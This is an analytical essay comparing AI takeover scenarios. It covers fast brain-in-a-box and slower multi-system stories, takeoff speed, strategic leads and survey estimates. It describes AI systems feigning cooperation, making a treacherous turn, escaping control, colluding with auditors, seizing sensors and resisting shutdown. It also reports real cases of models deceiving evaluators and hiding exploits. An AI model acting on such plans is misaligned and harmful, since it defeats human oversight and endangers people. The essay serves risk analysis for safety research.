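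The paper presents its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose specific numbers deserve little confidence. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy complained that half the inputs to one key estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and that the formal presentation could make guesses look like evidence. The 60% and 20% are best read as the judgement of people who have thought carefully about the problem. Even the less likely outcome would probably be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, with time for people to see that something was happening.

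The main objection to all such forecasts is that researchers need to run experiments, and experiments need computing power. Suppose researchers spend half of a project thinking and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast, the project still takes 50.5% of its original time, so it is only about twice as fast. Grace cites a similar criticism of Bostrom's argument by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who said that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes.

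Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If, in the same example, the experiments also become ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5% of its original time, which makes it about 18 times as fast. Their argument holds only if these efficiency gains continue when the supply of chips does not grow. Past data are a poor guide to whether they would, because laboratories were adding researchers and chips at the same time.

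### From intelligence to control

Grace lists Bostrom's stages of a takeover in *Superintelligence 8*. Researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It then becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows. Next, the system prepares covertly by making a robust long-term plan, pretending to be cooperative, and escaping human control if necessary. Finally, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition.

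Bostrom thinks several broad abilities would be especially useful to a system trying to seize control: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, earning money and amplifying its own intelligence. He calls an ability a superpower only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. A system doesn't need to start with all of them, because one that was very good at AI research could use that skill to develop the others.

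Bostrom calls the change from cooperation to open action the treacherous turn. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, explains why the change can be abrupt. A weak system achieves more of its goals through cooperation and trade, and its operators can shut it down if it misbehaves. Past some level of capability, it can achieve its goals by force and resist a shutdown. The factory system with 100 units of electricity reached that level when its chance of failure fell below 0.4.

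A good safety record can therefore mislead. Bostrom observes that among weak systems, greater intelligence can make an AI safer, so a company might gather years of sound evidence that its smarter models behave better. That pattern would reverse at the threshold. If AI approached the threshold gradually, some system would probably overestimate its own strength or lie badly enough for people to notice. The deception found in the o3 experiments was roughly this clumsy. But if a system went from harmless to unstoppable in a few days, people might never see this clumsy stage.

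Some people doubt that so much intelligence would bring so much power. In a review of the book, quoted by Grace, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom likens a superintelligence facing humanity to a human facing a mouse, but Davis asked whether an elephant facing a mouse might be a closer comparison.

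Participants in the reading group added that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people today but had very little of their power, because most of that power comes from accumulated culture. This supports Davis's case against raw intelligence as a source of power, but it is less reassuring about AI, which can start with much of that knowledge and share new knowledge between copies.

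### What the seizure of control assumes

In the companion piece to the 2021 post, Martin examined what each takeover story assumes about human decisions, competitive pressures, the AI's capabilities and hackability. In the brain-in-a-box scenario, few human decisions have to go wrong. Someone must choose to develop the system, and someone must then deploy it or fail to contain it. They might deploy it for profit, but Martin also mentions terrorism, crime, ideology and a last-ditch act of mutual destruction. If nobody releases the system, it might persuade its testers to release it or escape from the test environment.

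Martin argues that a scenario is less plausible when many crucial decisions must all go wrong, which favours this one because it requires few such failures. It also depends little on competitive pressures, which matter only before release. Hackability hardly matters either, because developers can correct a misbehaving system only if they notice the problem and have time to fix it, and here the system's capabilities grow too quickly for that. The system will therefore act on whatever flaws remain in its goals when the leap begins.

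In exchange, the scenario requires a very capable system, because it provokes opposition almost immediately and has to defeat everyone while starting from almost nothing. In slower scenarios, AI systems already run factories and control large amounts of money before they turn against people. A brain in a box has to gain control of infrastructure that belongs to others, which Martin thinks would more likely require skill in persuasion and cyberattack. It needs less of this skill if companies have already given AI agents wide access to their systems, but the more access they have given, the less the scenario resembles a brain in a box.

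### How large a lead would be enough

Whether a system gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage depends on the size of its lead as well as its absolute ability. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, reports Bostrom's observation that leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest rivals. A faster takeoff turns the same lead in time into a wider gap in capability. In the hyperbolic example, a rival about five weeks behind would have a capability of only 9 when the leader reached 100. Even a large advantage in capability may not be strategic. Grace notes that if many parties control copies of an AI, the copies may together outperform humanity without acting as one side.

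Economic comparisons suggest the lead would have to be enormous. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to the same post, argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still tends to do research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Its output would then be about $10 trillion a year, which he acknowledged was still a modest fraction of the world's total. With a 1,000-fold increase, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

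Some historical conquests suggest that a takeover might require far fewer resources. Commenters on the post pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that the Spaniards were also helped by disease, took rulers hostage, and gained many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions in which the AI advised one side and was somehow in charge when the war ended. These conquests are a good reason to doubt that a system must own a large share of the world's resources before it can win. But two famous successes are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, and the Spaniards faced societies that had never encountered anything like them.

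Christiano thought a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, because that world was completely unprepared. He would have been surprised if this were still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible. On his view, a takeover from a weak start depends on AI arriving abruptly as well as leaping ahead, because people who had watched AI approach human level for years would have had time to prepare.

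## How it differs from slower and many-system takeovers

In most of the other takeover stories that Clarke and Martin compared, people have years to prepare but still lose control. Each story differs from the outer-misaligned brain-in-a-box in speed, the number of systems, or the source of the bad goal. Changing only the source of the goal gives the inner-misaligned version, which would probably end the same way. Changing the speed or the number of systems matters more, because it changes which mistakes by people would lead to a takeover and how capable the AI has to be.

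### Several systems instead of one

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a fast takeover by many systems, a scenario Clarke and Martin call the Flash Economy. In this scenario, a company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build trading organisations that run themselves. After 60 days there are dozens of these organisations, and after 150 days they have deals with almost every major company. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day. They also choose much of the news that people read, so few people want to stop them. In the second year, three of the organisations start to cover the planet with factories, dividing it into sectors to avoid fighting one another. The factories gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

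Each organisation aims, roughly, to maximise production and exchange in its own industry, so the bad goal is much the same as in the brain-in-a-box scenario. There are many systems instead of one because the key software is public from the first day. Progress must be fast enough to surprise governments but slow enough for other developers to catch up, because publishing the code would have made little difference if the first system had become superintelligent over a weekend.

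With several systems, competition still matters after release, since a state that tries to slow the new economy soon falls behind the others. Critch also suspects factories that build more factories are more likely when many systems compete, because competition favours whichever system produces fastest.

### Slow progress with flawed objectives

Three of the stories have many outer-misaligned systems but no sudden jump. Clarke and Martin order them by how far the training objective is from what people want. They compare an objective to a system's window onto the world, made up of human ratings, statistics and camera feeds. Training teaches the system to make the view look good, so a wider window leaves less room for harm outside it.

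Of these scenarios, the first part of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives people the most time to notice and correct failures. Companies and governments train AI systems on goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, when they actually want less crime. For a while people notice the failures and improve the measures. Eventually that work becomes too complicated for human reasoning and also comes to depend on AI. People lose control without ever agreeing on when it happened. Clarke and Martin guess there is about an even chance that the systems leave some people alone, because it would be hard to keep extinction from showing up in so many measures.

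In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), the systems try to make the world look good to AI-assisted human judges. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. People respond sensibly by penalising a system if anyone later corrects an audit, auditing the auditors and installing more cameras. These fixes work for years, but they train the systems to prevent reports of trouble, not necessarily the trouble itself. In the end the systems take over the sensors and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano made alignment harder than he expects, society more competent and the outcome worse, placing the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each, and did not offer it as a forecast.

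Critch's Production Web has the narrowest window. Companies that refuse to automate their management fall behind, and the automated ones increasingly trade with one another until they no longer need people. Their objective is to maximize output, and it doesn't include even the appearance of human approval. The Production Web is therefore the slow takeover most similar to the outer-misaligned brain-in-a-box, and Clarke and Martin think extinction is its only likely outcome.

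Critch put more weight on the competition than on the objective. He wrote one version of the story in which managers lose their jobs first and another in which engineers do, and both end the same way. Christiano objected in the comments that companies whose AI served their shareholders would have no reason to value production for its own sake, or to let the food run out. The story seemed to him to involve ordinary misalignment. Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined a board that tells its automated chief executive to check in less often because the meetings slow the company down. Every board wishes the others would stop reducing oversight in this way, but they fail to reach an agreement.

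If Critch is right, improving each system's objective separately might not be enough to stop the Production Web. A good enough objective would prevent the outer-misaligned brain-in-a-box takeover, because there is only one system and it adopts the goal it was trained on.

### Learned goals and a single winner

The second part of *What failure looks like* combines slow progress with inner misalignment. Systems pick up goals, such as not being shut down, that are unrelated to their training objectives, and they behave well while they are weak. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few systems to fail or defect. The disruption spreads to others until people can no longer recover control. The systems need less sophistication than in Christiano's sensor story, because they don't have to keep anything looking good after people lose control.

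In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes the world in which he thinks takeover is most likely, one where AI systems already run factories and investment firms, write most code, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He thinks they would probably succeed if they all wanted to disempower humanity, and he expects this to be true even in futures that go well. His argument for danger is therefore mostly about whether they would want to, and whether many would act at once.

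Kokotajlo's story is also slow, but one project wins. Many groups have advanced AI, and the leading group keeps its discoveries to itself until it, or its AI, can defeat everyone else. The misalignment can be outer or inner.

| Story | Speed | Systems | Source of the bad goal | Point of no return | Competitive pressures | Room for warning shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer-misaligned brain-in-a-box | Fast | One | Crude training objective | After the intelligence explosion | Minor, and only before release | Very little |
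| Flash Economy | Fast, over months | Several | Crude training objective | When the factories are too well defended to stop | Strong | Little |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Slow | Many | Easily measured objectives | No clear point | Strong | Few visible accidents |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Slow | Many | Objective of looking good to people | When systems can seize the sensors | Strong, but people still make fixes | Many small accidents |
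| Production Web | Slow | Many | Crude training objective | Earlier, once people cannot stop production | Very strong | More, and more serious |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Slow | Many | Goals learned by accident | During a crisis | Strong | Possibly violent accidents |
| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | Slow | One winner among many | Outer or inner misalignment | When one project can defeat the rest | A race for economic or military power | Some, as many systems are in use |

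### Too little time, or too many mistakes

In the brain-in-a-box scenario, people fail to stop the AI because they don't have enough time. An account of a slower takeover has to include a reason why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years, sometimes after serious accidents. But the AI can be less capable, because the systems already control factories, money and perhaps weapons by the time they turn against people.

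In his companion piece, Martin offered two historical comparisons for judging whether people would carry on. The nuclear powers did not treat their nuclear weapons as ordinary ones, to be used whenever they offered a temporary advantage, but the world kept burning fossil fuels after there was plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s. Restraint is easier when the disaster has a precedent and would quickly follow the mistake. The first part of *What failure looks like* resembles climate change, because its benefits come early and its harms are gradual and disputed. The more violent slow stories resemble climate change less, so they require stronger pressures to deploy.

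Warning shots make this harder to explain. With a worse objective, training penalises fewer kinds of accident, so more visible accidents happen. Clarke and Martin infer that the Production Web needs especially strong competitive pressures. They are less consistent about Christiano's sensor story. Their joint post argues that its pressures must be somewhat stronger than in the first part of *What failure looks like*, because people carry on despite more accidents. Martin's companion piece argues that the pressures must be weaker, because people put so much effort into fixing the systems. Both effects are plausible. The pressure has to be strong enough that people keep the systems running, but not so strong that nobody repairs them.

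Hackability, or how well short-term fixes work, also matters much more when progress is slow. There is no catastrophe if the fixes always work, and repeated accidents will probably persuade people to stop if they never do. Martin therefore thinks the most dangerous case is one where fixes work on weak systems but fail on strong ones, because the early successes give people the confidence to hand over more power.

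A slow takeoff would not guarantee useful warnings. If AI systems could plan far ahead from the start, those running the factory and those auditing it would foresee being caught if they acted early, so they would wait. Accidents could also damage the institutions that people need in order to respond. Some warnings have already come, though. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was hiding exploits in its work, which is the kind of small accident that the slow-takeoff stories predict. This is evidence against the idea that people would learn nothing before the catastrophe, but it doesn't show that they will make good use of what they learn.

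Christiano saw fast and slow takeovers as related problems. He wrote in *What failure looks like* that a fast enough takeoff would move his expectations towards the familiar picture of one powerful system that surprises its creators. The same basic failures would then occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. His sensor story is centred on a world that takes about three years to go from "kind of weird" to the singularity (runaway technological change). He thought the scenario would be much scarier with a much faster takeoff, and much less scary with a slower one because people would have time to solve the problems.

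The exchange over Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI was about the same overlap. A coauthor of the 2021 post had excluded brain-in-a-box stories because in them nobody deliberately deploys a dangerous system at scale, and corrective measures have no time to work. The coauthor quoted Carlsmith's statement that he would not assume conditions such as a very fast takeoff. Shah answered that not assuming something is different from assuming its opposite. Carlsmith agreed that his analysis also covered fast and unipolar takeovers. He added that he had discussed deployment and warning shots partly to answer people who think humanity is safe as long as nothing like a brain in a box appears.

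Carlsmith's argument therefore still applies if AI arrives gradually. But it gives no particular support to a sudden jump, so a defender of the brain-in-a-box scenario has to argue for that separately.

### What a one-year lead is worth

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that one project could win without a sudden jump. He started from Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have beaten the world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead is only 0.3 to 3 years.

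Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo expected a leading project to keep its lead because secrets would not leak 10 to 100 times as fast. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this kind of takeoff.

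He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had made a serious mistake by confusing a lead measured in secret ideas with one measured in time. Suppose a project has 30 secret ideas and its rivals find 30 a year, which puts it a year ahead. If the rivals speed up to 300 a year, the same secrets keep it ahead for only five weeks. It would need 300 secret ideas to stay a year ahead. That is difficult if most of its progress comes from public research, which speeds up its rivals too.

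In a comment on the 2021 post, a co-author described two extremes. At one extreme, AI lets a year bring as much progress as a century would at today's pace, while a one-year lead is no harder to get than it is now. One project could then pull far ahead. At the other, everything speeds up equally, including the spread of ideas, and a one-year lead is as hard to get as a hundred-year lead would be today.

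The cases between them depend on how quickly rivals catch up. Suppose progress becomes 50 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, when, for the sake of the example, rivals took a year to match each advance:

| How much faster rivals catch up | Time they need | Lead, in years of Industrial Revolution progress |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 1 year | 50 |
| 5 times as fast | 73 days | 10 |
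| 50 times as fast | About a week | 1 |

Only the first of these leads is longer than Kokotajlo's 30 years. The commenter expected AI development to speed up more than the spread of ideas, because ideas spread through people and institutions. This would make a single winner more likely than in the past, but by a very uncertain amount.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he kept some of its premises. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to take over. It would not have to fight a war against the US government, because it might gain control of the government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism.

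### The gaps between developers in 2026

Measurements from 2026 suggest that rivals catch up in months. These measurements mostly compare the best closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January on its index of general capability. For cyber abilities, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of 3 December.

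The leading developers were also close to one another. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi 55, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. Those scores don't convert directly into months of lead, but no developer appears to be far ahead.

On Kokotajlo's assumptions, even 93 days could matter. If progress were 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution and the followers stayed 93 days behind, the lead would be worth about 25 years of Industrial Revolution progress, slightly less than his 30 years. If the followers sped up too, the lead would be worth much less. A gap measured at the 2026 pace of progress doesn't show which would happen.

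Scores on public tests can also make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide to general ability.

More fundamentally, outsiders can test only the models they have access to. A laboratory might use a much stronger system internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. In Kokotajlo's story, the leading companies "go quiet" as progress accelerates, so public measurements miss their growing lead. Rivals may have unreleased systems too, so even when the gap between public models is small, the gap between private ones could be large or nonexistent. The measurements are evidence against a lone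 leader among developers who use similar methods and release their models regularly, but they reveal little about a secret project or the undiscovered kind of algorithm that Byrnes expects.

### What researchers thought, and a later way to sort the stories

The August 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett comes closest to measuring how plausible researchers found these stories. Its five named scenarios had almost equal medians, and "other scenarios" had a higher median of 20%. "Superintelligence", the survey's brain-in-a-box story, had a lower quartile of 5%, an upper quartile of 20% and a mean of 16%. The mean was also 16% for the second part of *What failure looks like*, and slightly higher, at 18%, for the first part. As a group, the respondents did not clearly favour a fast takeover or a slow one.

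These probabilities are conditional on AI having caused an existential catastrophe. The median respondent put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 10%, according to Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021). Someone who gave 10% to a catastrophe and 10% to "Superintelligence" given a catastrophe would therefore give that scenario a 1% chance overall. Alexander was surprised that war and misuse did not rank above the more speculative stories, since people might use AI to destroy themselves before a superintelligence could.

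The survey gives no probability for the outer-misaligned brain-in-a-box, because its question did not separate outer from inner misalignment. If Clarke and Martin were right that the inner-misaligned version worries more people, the outer-misaligned one would have the smaller share of the probability, but nobody asked the respondents to compare the two. The 69% who had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field were judging both versions together. The survey answers are more than six years old and predate every AI model whose behaviour or scores are relevant to the question now.

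A later classification, *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022) by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, puts less emphasis on speed. It sorts AI risk stories by the technical cause of the misalignment and by the path to catastrophe. The cause can be specification gaming, in which the training feedback is flawed, or goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to bad behaviour in new situations. The catastrophe can come from misaligned systems that seek power or from the interaction of many systems.

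The outer-misaligned brain-in-a-box belongs in the same category as specification gaming and power-seeking, and so does a slow takeover by a system trained on the same flawed feedback. This grouping fits Carlsmith's view that the danger of power-seeking does not depend on a fast takeoff. It is less useful for deciding how to prepare, because it does not separate a takeover that allows years for repairs from one that allows days.
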